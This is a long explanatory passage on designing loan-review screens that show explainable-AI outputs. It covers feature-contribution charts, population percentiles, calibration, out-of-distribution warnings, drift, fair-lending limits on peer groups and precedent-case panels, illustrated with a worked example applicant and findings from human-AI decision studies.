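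Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that first checks whether the chart on the screen contains the answer to a person's question. If it does not, the chatbot explains why and provides a chart that does. They tested it online with 316 people, half of whom saw contribution charts. One group received only the chart and a brief note on its meaning. A second group could also question a limited chatbot that explained what the chart could not show, and a third group used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without help. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

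| Contribution charts | Chart and note | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the chart held the answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Correct when it did not | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

With only a note, people recognised fewer than three in ten of the questions that could not be answered from the chart. The full Navigator more than doubled that share, although about a third of the answers were still wrong. The participants were members of the public, most of whom knew little about AI, and the test measured understanding, not lending decisions. Professional reviewers may do better because they see such charts every day and could receive training, but the study includes no figure for them.

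The type of model also affects how much harm a misreading does. In Ms Brandt's model, every weight has a fixed sign, so a reviewer who assumes that lower utilisation would reduce her estimated risk is right, although the chart alone does not show this. With a neural network or boosted trees, the same assumption can be wrong for some applicants. A lender that uses such a model could let reviewers change a fact about the applicant and run the model again to see how the score changes.

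Lenders should not rely on reviewers to report the problem. Participants in the online study rated the contribution chart about equally easy to understand whether or not they had learned its limits.

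## Population comparisons: how unusual this applicant is

The contribution chart shows the reviewer that Ms Brandt's debts, at 42% of her income, raised her estimated risk, but not how often the lender sees such debts. A second panel can provide this population context, which is where an applicant's facts and score lie among those of other people. It can answer four questions, each of which requires different records.

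| Question | Whose records answer it | Ms Brandt (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| How rare is a value? | Any group whose values the lender knows | Her debt share is higher than that of 88% of applicants |
| How did people with similar values repay? | Past borrowers with debts of 40–45% of income | 72 of 800 defaulted, or 9% |
| Do predicted risks match observed defaults? | Past borrowers with similar scores | The model predicted 19% on average, and 21.7% defaulted |
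| Has the model seen enough people like her? | The loans from which the lender estimated the model | She has fewer close matches than most, but enough to avoid a warning |

A percentile answers only the question of rarity. It cannot measure risk, or how far a reviewer should trust the model.

### The choice of reference population

A percentile is the share of a group, called the reference population, with a lower value than the applicant's. Choosing a different reference population changes the percentile, just as choosing a different baseline changes a feature contribution.

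| Reference population | Percentile of debts at 42% of income |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 88th |
| Approved borrowers | 94th |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 87th |
| People in the first year of a job | 61st |

The comparison with defaulters is the easiest to misread. Most defaulters had moderate debts because most borrowers do, so the fact that Ms Brandt has heavier debts than 87% of defaulters is less damning than it sounds. The lender learns more by comparing how common such debts are among defaulters and among other borrowers. Suppose 750 of its 15,000 past borrowers defaulted. If 9.6% of the defaulters and 5.1% of the others had debts between 40% and 45% of income, the odds of default in that band are about 1.9 times the overall odds.

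Ms Brandt's debts look ordinary for someone who recently changed jobs. This may help a reviewer who suspects a typing error or unusual circumstances behind the figure. It does not make the debts easier to repay, and people in new jobs may default more often as a group. The model adds the same amount for debts of 42% however long the applicant has been in the job. A reviewer who discounts the debts because they are normal for a new employee therefore removes part of the estimate without learning anything new about her.

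All applicants are probably the best standard comparison group, since they are the people the reviewer sees. The screen can show a peer group beside them, with a label such as "applicants in their first year of a job".

### Percentile markers and histograms

The simplest display is a marker on a line from 0 to 100. Colouring the ends red could mislead reviewers, because a rare value is not necessarily a risky one. An applicant with thirty years in the same job would be rarer than Ms Brandt, and those years would lower the log-odds of default by 3.1 compared with the average applicant. A single missed payment might appear in 15% of files, yet it doubles the odds of default compared with a clean record.

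Percentiles also distort distances. Moving from debts of 30% to 32%, in the crowded middle of the distribution, might put an applicant ahead of eight more of every hundred applicants, while moving from 50% to 52% might put her ahead of only one more. The model adds 0.08 to the log-odds in both cases. A histogram shows how many people fall in each range of values, so the reviewer can see this crowding.

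Percentiles are ambiguous when many applicants have the same value. If 75% of applicants have no missed payments, Ms Brandt's clean record is at the 0th percentile when the software counts only lower values, and at the 75th when it counts equal ones too. "Same as 75% of applicants" would be clearer than either number.

### Default rates by score band

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual default rates. For example, about 20% of the borrowers it gives a 20% chance of default should default. To check this, a lender groups past borrowers by score and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who defaulted.

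| Score band | Loans | Average prediction | Observed default rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | 6,000 | 4% | 4.0% | 3.5–4.5% |
| 8–16% | 600 | 12% | 11.0% | 9–14% |
| 16–25% | 120 | 19% | 21.7% | 15–30% |

The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying default rates that fit the data reasonably well. Ms Brandt's band contains only 120 loans, too few to show whether lending in the band is profitable, because the interval includes both her own 18.2% and the break-even point of 16.7%. With ten times as many loans and the same default rate, the interval would shrink to 19–24%, and the average loan in the band would clearly lose money. The band's default rate also leaves out applicants whom reviewers refused (the selective labels problem).

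A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |observed rateₖ − average predictionₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of loans in band k and n is the total. For Ms Brandt's lender, the result is only 0.14 percentage points, even though the error in her band is 2.7 points, because that band holds less than 2% of the loans. A reviewer of referred cases needs the error for the applicant's band rather than this overall figure.

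*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) measured calibration on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The raw default probabilities from a boosted-tree model had a calibration error of 29 percentage points on loans made in 2018, probably because the training gave defaults extra weight, which pushes estimates up. Adjusting the probabilities with a fitted S-shaped curve cut the error to 6 points and lowered one applicant's estimate from 90% to 61%.

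This conversion leaves all applicants in the same order, so their score percentiles stay the same. A reviewer therefore can't detect poor calibration from a percentile. A well-calibrated model may also separate people poorly. The corrected model had a Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) of 0.127. Predicting the overall default rate for every borrower would have scored 0.133, only slightly worse.

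### Applicants unlike those in the training data

A model produces a probability for any file that has the right fields, even one unlike any in its training data. If Ms Brandt's lender used to refuse everyone with less than six months in the job, the training data would include no borrowers with only five months, as she has, even if five months is common among applicants. The model would extend the pattern it found among people with longer service. A check for this problem has to compare her with the borrowers whose loans were used to train the model, because she could look ordinary among applicants.

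*A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2023) tested conventional models on data distributed differently from their training data. The models were strongly biased towards regions where training examples were dense. In the experiments with more input variables, performance usually fell by over 25%.

The simplest check warns when a fact lies outside the range in the training data, but it misses unusual combinations. Three missed payments and an almost unused card may each be common, even if hardly any borrower has both. A better check puts all the facts on the same scale and calculates the applicant's average distance from perhaps the 50 closest training loans. It then does the same for every training loan. The screen shows a warning if the applicant's average distance is greater than that of 99% of the training loans. Ms Brandt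 might be at 93%, which is unusual but below the threshold.

That threshold is a practical choice. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system that sends unfamiliar cases to a person but keeps the threshold adjustable, because the algorithm may still do better than the person on mildly unusual ones. A warning is therefore a reason to look harder at a case, but it doesn't by itself justify overriding the model.

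### How people handle unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested the expectation that people do best on cases unlike those the model was trained on. Each of their three tasks had 1,296 online workers. For the two tasks about defendants, they trained the models only on people above their mid-twenties and treated younger defendants as unfamiliar cases. For the third, guessing a profession from a biography, the unfamiliar cases were short texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from unaided people and from the model alone.

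| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

People with the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but no form of assistance made people significantly better than the model. Much of the narrowing came from the model's decline, and unaided participants also found young defendants harder to judge. Encouragingly, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases in the two tasks about defendants, though not in the biography task.

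The screens that Liu and colleagues used did not mark the unfamiliar cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a warning about unusual cases with 800 members of the public who estimated the prices of New York apartments. Their model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment of 350 square feet with three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. Their estimates were further from the model's inflated price than those of the other participants.

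Without the warning, participants who could see the model's weights corrected its mistake less than those who saw only its prediction. The warning removed this difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In an earlier experiment, people who had made their own estimate before seeing the model did not show the difference either. A lender could reasonably place the warning above the contribution chart, so that a reviewer sees it first.

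However, the model had overpriced both apartments that carried a warning, so the experiment could not show whether people also overcorrect when the model's prediction for an unusual case is sound. Most people also know that a third bathroom adds little to a tiny apartment. A loan reviewer may have no similar intuition about an unusual borrower, though she can ask for documents.

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, studied people who had to handle both ordinary and unusual cases. They adjusted the model's predictions by too similar an amount for both kinds, when they should have adjusted more for the unusual ones. As a result, they ended up 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. A warning on unusual cases reduced this deviation by 35%, an endorsement of ordinary cases by 28%, and both together by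 49%. The messages also worked when cases lay just outside the training range. These results support designing review screens to state when a case is well covered by the training data, as well as to warn when it is not.

These experiments tested warnings, not percentile markers, histograms or default rates by band. The audit with fraud analysts displayed the score's percentile but compared only different contribution charts. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) presents a display that groups 10,459 home-equity credit cases by the similarity of the explanations for a model's predictions. In the paper's worked example, an analyst uses the display to find borrowers whom the model wrongly rates as good because they have clean records and favourable outside scores. The paper measures the software's speed and the quality of its groupings but leaves a user study for later. None of this research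 tests whether a population panel, by itself, improves a reviewer's credit decisions.

### Thin files

A thin file, meaning that the bureau holds few records about an applicant, can make the applicant look misleadingly normal. If the lender fills in a missing card utilisation with the average of 38%, a percentile marker will put the applicant near the middle even though the actual figure is unknown. The panel should show "no data" instead.

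Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, examine a different disadvantage, which is that some people may receive scores that are harder to explain. Their hybrid model starts with a logistic regression and adds a correction from boosted trees. For each person, it calculates the explainable share:

ρ = p / (p + |correction|)

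Here p is the regression's probability. Kanziga and colleagues call a decision fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and driven by machine learning if ρ is below 0.7. On Taiwanese credit card data, 6.3% of cases were fully interpretable and 65.1% were driven by machine learning. On survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, the shares were 6.4% and 59.4%.

In the East African data, the opaque group contained 66% of rural respondents and 48% of urban ones. The gap by education was wider, with 68% of people with primary schooling or less in the group, against 36% of those with more. Men and women were about equally likely to be in it. Kanziga and colleagues had expected thin-file applicants to depend more on the opaque correction, but their average ρ was 0.72, slightly above the overall 0.70. The regression's predictions for these applicants were so confident that the model made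 little use of the correction.

The East African model predicted whether people had a bank account, not whether they would default, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to loan decisions. The survey had no bureau files, so "thin file" meant a low combined score for education, phone access and formal employment. The ratio also depends partly on the applicant's starting risk. If the trees added three percentage points to Ms Brandt's 18.2%, her ρ would be 0.86, but adding the same three points for a safer applicant at 5% would give 0.63 and put that applicant in the opaque group.

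A high ρ is also no evidence that the model was trained on many similar people. A regression can give a confident prediction for someone far from its training data, so a review screen would need a separate warning for such applicants.

### Populations that drift

Reference populations change over time, which lenders call drift. If rising living costs push up other people's debts, Ms Brandt's 42% might fall from the 88th percentile to the 75th while her finances stay the same. A panel should show the dates of its comparison group.

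Lenders often measure drift with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new shareₖ − old shareₖ) × ln(new shareₖ / old shareₖ)

If the shares of applicants with low, medium and high card utilisation move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the population stability index is 0.06. A common rule of thumb is that a value above 0.25 indicates a major shift. In Tiwari's Lending Club data, the index for card utilisation was 0.33 between the training years (2007 to 2016) and 2018.

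The model ranked borrowers about as well in 2018 as in 2017 despite this shift. The overall default rate was less stable, going from 19.7% in the training years to 23.1% in 2017 and 15.8% in 2018. Some of the fall in 2018 may be an artefact, because Tiwari counted only loans already repaid in full or written off, and many of the newest loans would still have been running. But a real change of that size would make a default rate from the training years a poor guide for a reviewer today.

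Lenders also discover some kinds of drift late. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that the only drift anyone can identify before outcomes arrive is a change in the input data. Ms Brandt's lender can notice this month that applicants have heavier debts, but if the same debts have become riskier, it will find out only as borrowers start to miss payments.

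### Peer groups and fair-lending law

A comparison seems more relevant when the peer group is narrower, and sex, age and nationality are among the easiest ways to narrow it, but fair-lending law protects these characteristics. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, age or national origin, although a statistically sound scoring system may use age within limits. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive prohibits discrimination against legal residents of the EU by nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex and age.

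Suppose debts of 42% are at the 84th percentile among women and the 91st among men. A reviewer who relied on these figures would find the same debts more worrying in a man than in Ms Brandt. The reviewer still makes the decision, but the chart would encourage them to treat two people with identical finances differently because of their sex.

Removing these characteristics does not fully solve the problem. People in the first year of a job are probably younger than other applicants, so even that peer group can partly stand in for age. A lender can check who is in each group before putting it on the screen.

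There is also some evidence that people give such characteristics too much attention when they can see them. In an exploratory part of their study, Liu and colleagues asked participants which facts mattered in the tasks about defendants. Participants who could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed were more likely to focus on age and race, and less likely to identify the facts that most affected the model's predictions.

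## Precedent cases: what happened to similar past applicants

A population panel shows where Ms Brandt falls among thousands of people, but doesn't show any of them individually. A third panel can show her reviewer a few precedent cases, which are past applicants who resembled her. It can include the lender's decision on each and, for those who borrowed, whether they repaid.

A past applicant's file may contain facts that the model never uses, such as an earlier reviewer's note about a permanent contract. A reviewer looking for something the score doesn't reflect may find it there. But a few past cases are weak evidence about risk, and which ones appear depends on how the software measures similarity.

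### Precedents, prototypes and counterfactuals

The word "precedent" comes from law, where a court must follow certain earlier decisions or explain why the present case differs. An old lending decision does not bind Ms Brandt's reviewer in this way. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes a procedure closer to the legal one for aligning human and machine decisions, which is to retrieve past cases, select the ones that apply, and then reach a judgement. A list of similar applicants covers only the retrieval, so the reviewer still has to judge whether each case is relevant.

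The decision in a precedent case is evidence of whether the lender treats similar people alike, and the outcome is evidence about risk. If the lender refused a man much like Ms Brandt in 2023, refusing her would be consistent with that decision, but nobody knows whether he would have repaid.

A prototype is a typical member of a group, such as the borrower who best represents everyone who defaulted last year, and it need not resemble Ms Brandt. A counterfactual is a hypothetical version of Ms Brandt with some details changed, so it has no loan outcome to learn from. For example, if her card utilisation were 70% instead of 78%, her probability of default would be 16.5%, just under the break-even point.

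### Measuring similarity

Suppose the lender's records include two earlier applicants, Mr Keller and Ms Novak.

| Fact | Ms Brandt | Mr Keller | Ms Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of income | 42% | 40% | 43% |
| Card utilisation | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Time in current job | 5 months | 45 months | 6 months |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Housing | Rents | Rents | Owns |

The simplest measure treats the four numbers as coordinates and takes the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Mr Keller is 40.2 away from Ms Brandt, and Ms Novak is 2.6 away from her. Nearly all of Mr Keller's distance comes from the 40 extra months in his job. If the lender recorded the same time in years, his distance would fall to 5.6.

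Analysts therefore scale the facts first, dividing each difference by the spread of that fact in the lender's records. Housing needs a different treatment because "rents" and "owns" are categories. The statistician John Gower proposed a measure in 1971 that handles both:

d(a, b) = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For a numerical fact, dᵢ is the difference between the two people's values divided by the range of that fact. For a category, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The analyst can choose each weight w. Suppose the ranges are 80 points for debt, 100 points for utilisation, 400 months for the job and 10 missed payments, and all the weights are equal. Mr Keller's distance on the four numerical facts is 0.041 and Ms Novak's is 0.034. Adding housing makes Mr Keller the closer of the two, because a mismatch in a category counts as much as the difference between the longest and the shortest job in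 the records.

Equal weights also don't reflect how much each fact matters for repayment. A lender can instead multiply each difference by the weight its credit model gives that fact. Ms Novak's single missed payment then counts for 0.70 and Mr Keller's 40 months for 0.40.

| Measure | Mr Keller | Ms Novak | More similar to Ms Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, unscaled | 40.2 | 2.6 | Ms Novak |
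| Gower, four numerical facts | 0.041 | 0.034 | Ms Novak |
| Gower, with housing | 0.033 | 0.227 | Mr Keller |
| Differences weighted by the credit model | 0.54 | 0.78 | Mr Keller |

One measure puts Mr Keller at the top of the reviewer's panel, and another puts Ms Novak there. The lender's model would give Mr Keller an 11.5% chance of default, which is fairly safe, and Ms Novak 31.0%, which the lender would now refuse automatically.

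Matching people on the score alone would be worse. An applicant with three missed payments, debts equal to 25% of income, utilisation of 30% and 75 months in the job also scores 18.2%, but a reviewer would learn little about Ms Brandt from that person's file.

### Similarity taken from the model

The software can also use more complex models to measure similarity. With a set of decision trees, it can count how often two applicants end up in the same final branch. If they do so in 240 of 300 trees, their similarity is 0.8. With a neural network, it can compare the two applicants' numbers in the last layer before the prediction.

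These measures reflect what the model has learned about risk, but a person may not see the cases they select as similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, asked people which of two pictures looked more like a third, and trained a network on these answers as well as on the correct labels. Members of the public who saw neighbours chosen by this network identified pneumonia on chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with neighbours from a network trained only on the labels. A lender could collect the same kind of answers from its underwriters. It is unknown whether these would help as much with rows of numbers, since people can't see at a glance that two credit files are alike.

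A lender also has to decide whether the neighbours are meant to explain the score or to help the reviewer catch the model's mistakes. The software should use the model's own measure of similarity to explain the score. That measure is a poor choice for catching mistakes, because it leaves out whatever the model leaves out. The model that scored Ms Brandt, for example, would match her equally well with people on permanent contracts and people on probation.

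### Choosing a varied set

The nearest neighbours may all resemble one another, in which case five files tell the reviewer little more than one. ProtoDash, a method that Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, introduced, avoids this by choosing a small set of cases that together represent a target. The target can be a whole dataset or a single applicant. For a single applicant, the method looks for the cases and weights that maximise

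Σ wⱼsⱼ − ½ ΣΣ wᵢwⱼkᵢⱼ, with no weight below zero

Here sⱼ is the similarity of case j to the applicant, and kᵢⱼ is the similarity between chosen cases i and j. The first term rewards resemblance to the applicant, and the second penalises cases that duplicate each other.

Suppose past applicants A, B and C have similarities to Ms Brandt of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50. A and B are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.30. ProtoDash picks A first and gives it a weight of 0.90. It then subtracts from each remaining candidate's score the part that A already covers. This leaves B with 0.85 − 0.95 × 0.90, which is slightly below zero, and C with 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.23. ProtoDash therefore picks C next, although B is much more like Ms Brandt. After it recalculates both weights and rescales them to add up to 100%, A has 77% and C has 23%.

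C's 23% weight measures how much C adds to A, not how similar C is to Ms Brandt. ProtoDash is designed to skip near-duplicates, so if thirty people just like A had all repaid, the panel would still show only one of them. The share of defaulters among the cases it selects is therefore not an estimate of anyone's risk.

### IBM's tutorial for loan officers

AI Explainability 360, IBM's software toolkit, includes a credit tutorial that uses ProtoDash to show a loan officer similar applicants. The tutorial uses the same 10,459 home-equity credit lines that the MELODY display groups. A borrower counts as "Bad" after falling at least 90 days behind within 24 months of opening the account, and 52% did. A small neural network predicts this outcome from 23 facts and is correct on 72% of test cases.

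For an applicant whom the network predicts to be Bad, the tutorial retrieves five cases. One carries 78% of the weight and matches the applicant well. It has 19 satisfactory accounts to the applicant's 17, and both have clean payment records. The others are poor matches. One had borrowed 232% of the limit on cards and similar credit, and another had 66 credit enquiries in six months, compared with the applicant's 5. A third has an external risk score of zero, which probably stands for missing data. The officer in the tutorial concludes that the applicant poses similar risks to these people and refuses the loan.

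That conclusion has less support than it seems to. The code restricts ProtoDash's search to people for whom the network made the same prediction, so an applicant predicted to be Bad can never be matched with someone predicted to be Good. The label under each case is also the network's prediction, although it appears in the column for repayment. The network was wrong about 26% of the people in its training data, so some of the five may have paid on time. The tutorial calls them "rejected applicants", but the data describe payments on accounts that a lender had opened.

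*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes the toolkit, includes a screen from a related web demonstration. A loan officer considering an applicant called "Robert" sees three customers under a heading about their repayment outcomes. All three defaulted, with similarities to Robert of 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108, and the officer turns him down for the time being. If about half the customers in the data defaulted, three picked at random would all be defaulters about one time in seven. The screen highlights the values that match Robert's, but not the fact that one of the three had once been more than 90 days late on an account, which Robert never had.

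A lender that copies this design should search all past applicants, whatever the model predicted, and label each one with the actual outcome.

### Twenty neighbours

Suppose Ms Brandt's lender retrieves the 20 past applicants most similar to her. It had refused 8 of them and lent to the other 12, of whom 3 defaulted and 9 repaid.

Three of the 12 borrowers defaulted, a rate of 25%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 53%. The model's estimate of 18.2% for Ms Brandt falls within that interval. With so few borrowers, one default fewer or more would have changed the rate to 17% or 33%. If each borrower had an 18.2% chance of default, three or more would default in 38% of such groups. The result therefore gives the reviewer no reason to think that the model is wrong about Ms Brandt.

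The eight refusals add a separate uncertainty. The default rate among the 20 could be anywhere from 15%, if all eight would have repaid, to 55%, if all eight would have defaulted. Allowing for chance as well widens the range to between about 5% and 74%.

A larger group reduces only one of these uncertainties. With 200 neighbours, 120 loans and 30 defaults, the interval for the borrowers narrows to 18–33%, but the bounds for the whole group stay at 15% and 55%. The two-hundredth neighbour is also likely to be much less similar to Ms Brandt than the twentieth.

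An accurate label would read: "Of the 20 most similar past applicants, 12 received loans, of whom 9 repaid and 3 defaulted. Whether the other 8 would have repaid is unknown." A label such as "similar applicants default 25% of the time" would go far beyond what the lender knows. Loans that are still running need their own category, since a borrower who has paid for six months may still default.

The reviewer should not average the 25% with the model's 18.2% either. The lender estimated its model from past loans that probably include these twelve, so the average would count them twice.

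The individual files can still be useful. Suppose that among the 12 borrowers, 1 of the 8 with permanent contracts defaulted and 2 of the 4 on probation did. If contract type made no difference, a split at least this unfavourable to people on probation would happen by chance about 24% of the time, so the reviewer can't quantify the effect. But the comparison is a reason to ask Ms Brandt which kind of contract she has, and her answer is more useful than the neighbours' default rate.

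### What reject inference assumes

Lenders can estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, using methods known as reject inference. All of these methods rely on an assumption that cannot be tested with the lender's own repayment records.

| Assumption about the 8 refused applicants | Defaults among them | Rate among all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All would have repaid | 0 | 15% |
| Same default rate as the 12 borrowers | 2 | 25% |
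| 2.5 times the borrowers' rate | 5 | 40% |
| All would have defaulted | 8 | 55% |

The most common assumption is that refused applicants would have behaved like borrowers with the same recorded facts. The assumption is reasonable when a fixed rule based on those facts made every decision. It fails when reviewers used information missing from the records, as in the earlier example of people who had been in their jobs only a short time, where refused applicants would have defaulted 2.5 times as often as approved ones.

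Assuming equal rates also adds false precision. It turns 3 defaults among 12 people into 5 among 20, which narrows the interval to 11–47%, although the lender has learned nothing about the other eight.

Some lenders ask a credit bureau how refused applicants fared with loans from other lenders. This provides real outcomes, but only for applicants who found credit elsewhere, perhaps for a smaller amount or at a higher rate. The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally refuse, but this is expensive. Using the profit and loss figures for Ms Brandt's loan, the lender would expect to lose €120,000 by approving 100 applicants with a 30% default risk.

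### An experiment with true labels

The best-known evidence in favour of similar cases comes from a study of 26 people, who talked aloud as they worked. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared similar cases with feature contributions on two tasks. Half the participants used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half used a short biography to judge which of five professions someone had.

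Each participant practised on five cases with feedback and then decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same 16 cases in a different order, with a model's prediction for each. For eight of them the screen also showed feature contributions from LIME, and for the other eight it showed the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately included many of the model's mistakes, so the model was right in only 10 of the 16 cases.

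| Percentage correct | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Model alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| With model and feature contributions | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| With model and two neighbours | 71.1 | 71.2 |

Participants did better with neighbours than either they or the model did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Always copying the nearest neighbour's true answer would have been right in only 63% of income cases and 60% of profession cases, so participants were not simply copying. Their improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) and marginal for income (p = 0.07).

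The two kinds of evidence differed most when the model was wrong. When the counts for both tasks are added together, participants were right in 34 of 78 such decisions with neighbours, compared with 38 when working alone. With feature contributions they were right in only 16 of 78, compared with 31 alone. Neighbours therefore let people keep most of their own correct judgements, while feature contributions led them to abandon about half. Neighbours did little to help people correct the model's errors beyond what they could do by themselves.

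Chen and colleagues trace much of this to the screen sometimes showing that the model had been wrong about both neighbours. The pattern is clear in their counts for decisions where the model was also wrong about the current case.

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions | Participant correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

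The signal never appeared when the model was right about the current case, so it never misled anyone. Participants noticed it easily and became keen to discredit the prediction. Similar past cases also left participants free to read the current case first, whereas feature contributions led some to dispute the size of individual bars. People who doubted their own judgement often deferred to the model when they found nothing obviously wrong with its chart.

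The study is small, and 73% of the participants often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts. They saw every case twice. No condition showed the prediction without an explanation, so the comparison with working alone cannot separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the prediction. The comparison between neighbours and feature contributions does not have this problem.

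The signal would be much weaker in lending because most borrowers repay. Even among people with Ms Brandt's risk of 18.2%, two given neighbours would both default only about 3% of the time. The signal would also work in only one direction, since a reviewer can see people the model rated as good risks who then defaulted, but rarely people it rated as bad risks who repaid, because the lender gave few of them a loan.

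### Later and contrary results

A larger experiment on loans found no benefit. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 members of the public to accept or reject eight loan applications each, with a small bonus for every correct answer. One of the six groups saw the three nearest past applications. Seeing them had no measurable effect on accuracy, on how often people followed the model, or on how hard they found the task.

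Cau and Spano showed the model's prediction next to each neighbour, whereas the earlier study showed the true answer, so their participants could not see that the model had been wrong about similar people. The correct answers were also the decisions recorded in the data, not repayments. In one case where the model was confident and wrong, only 14.6% of all participants got the right answer.

Chen and colleagues similarly explain why Wang and Yin had earlier found no advantage for examples over feature explanations. Wang and Yin chose only examples that the model had predicted correctly, which removes the same warning. A stock-trading study by Cau and Spano suggests that examples can do harm. People followed a confident but mistaken model more often when they saw examples than when they saw feature contributions or rules.

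*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reran a version of the income task with 14 language models in place of the human participants. The original participants had done best with neighbours, next best unaided and worst with feature contributions. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with that order, and for eight the uncertainty interval was entirely above zero. But with only three conditions, a model can swap two adjacent places and still have a correlation of 0.5. Only four models reproduced the order exactly. The exercise shows that the ranking is not peculiar to the 26 original participants, but it can't establish how loan reviewers would behave.

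These studies suggest that it is better to show similar past cases with their true outcomes than with predicted ones. They do not establish that showing similar cases improves credit decisions, because none of them used repayment as the outcome to predict or professional reviewers as participants.

### Objections to reasoning from past cases

A single striking default can make a stronger impression than a default rate. Suppose the panel has room for only 3 of the 12 borrowers and picks them at random. In 38% of draws the reviewer would see no defaulters, and in 13% most of the borrowers shown would be defaulters. Two reviewers could therefore form opposite impressions from the same evidence. The obvious remedy is to show the default count for all 20 neighbours above the individual files, though none of these experiments tested whether reviewers then give it enough weight.

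Showing one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted also distorts the odds, though it looks fairer. Liu, Tian and colleagues use the term "neutral decision support" for a similar arrangement, which shows the nearest neighbour from each class without the model's prediction. This suits their task of telling butterflies from moths, but for Ms Brandt it would suggest even odds when the model's estimate is less than one in five.

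Past refusals can also reflect prejudice. Suppose earlier reviewers were too quick to refuse single parents, and six of the eight refused neighbours were single parents. A reviewer who treats the eight refusals as warnings would repeat the mistake. It is better to show refused applicants as "refused, outcome unknown" and keep them out of the default rate. If the panel left them out entirely, the reviewer would see 12 outcomes and no sign that 8 are missing. Showing a model's predictions for past applicants carries the same danger, since a biased model's predictions for them would appear to support its prediction for the new applicant.

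The lender also chooses how to measure similarity, and a careless or self-interested choice can steer the reviewer. Liu, Tian and colleagues describe an extreme version called persuasive decision support, in which the software shows the nearest case whose outcome matches the model's prediction and the most distant case whose outcome doesn't. They used it only to test their method and warn that it would probably cause over-reliance in practice. A lender can defend its choice by testing different measures on old loans. For each measure, it hides each loan's outcome in turn and estimates it from the most similar loans, then selects the measure with the smallest error. It should do this before reviewers see the panel and keep the measure fixed afterwards.

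That test cannot guarantee a good match for any one applicant, so the reviewer needs to see how each neighbour differs from the applicant. Cau and Spano's screen highlighted the values that differed, which is more useful than highlighting the matches, as IBM's did. The reviewer would then notice Mr Keller's 45 months in his job at once.

The last objection concerns the privacy of past applicants, who gave the lender their details to get a loan, not to serve as examples. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Even without a name, a reviewer may recognise a neighbour from their debts, job history and missed payments, especially at a small local bank. The lender can replace exact values with bands and show totals by default, but each detail it removes makes the files less useful. In Mr Keller's file, for example, the note about a permanent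 contract is the most helpful entry but also one of the most personal.

The lender also cannot show Mr Keller's file to Ms Brandt if she asks for an explanation. Telling her that she resembles three people who defaulted would give her nothing to check or dispute. A reviewer who refuses her after reading the precedent cases must therefore find the reason in her own application, such as an unfinished probation period.

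## How the three panels are combined on one screen

A lender that has built all three panels still has to decide what Ms Brandt's reviewer sees first, what stays closed until the reviewer opens it, and what the software records. The reviewer has about twenty minutes for the case and may not get far past the top of the screen.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

The screen can show the model's recommendation first, for the reviewer to accept or reject, or the reviewer can record a provisional decision before seeing it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the second order as a form of "cognitive forcing", meaning a design that makes people think about the case when they decide. A milder form hides the recommendation until the reviewer asks for it.

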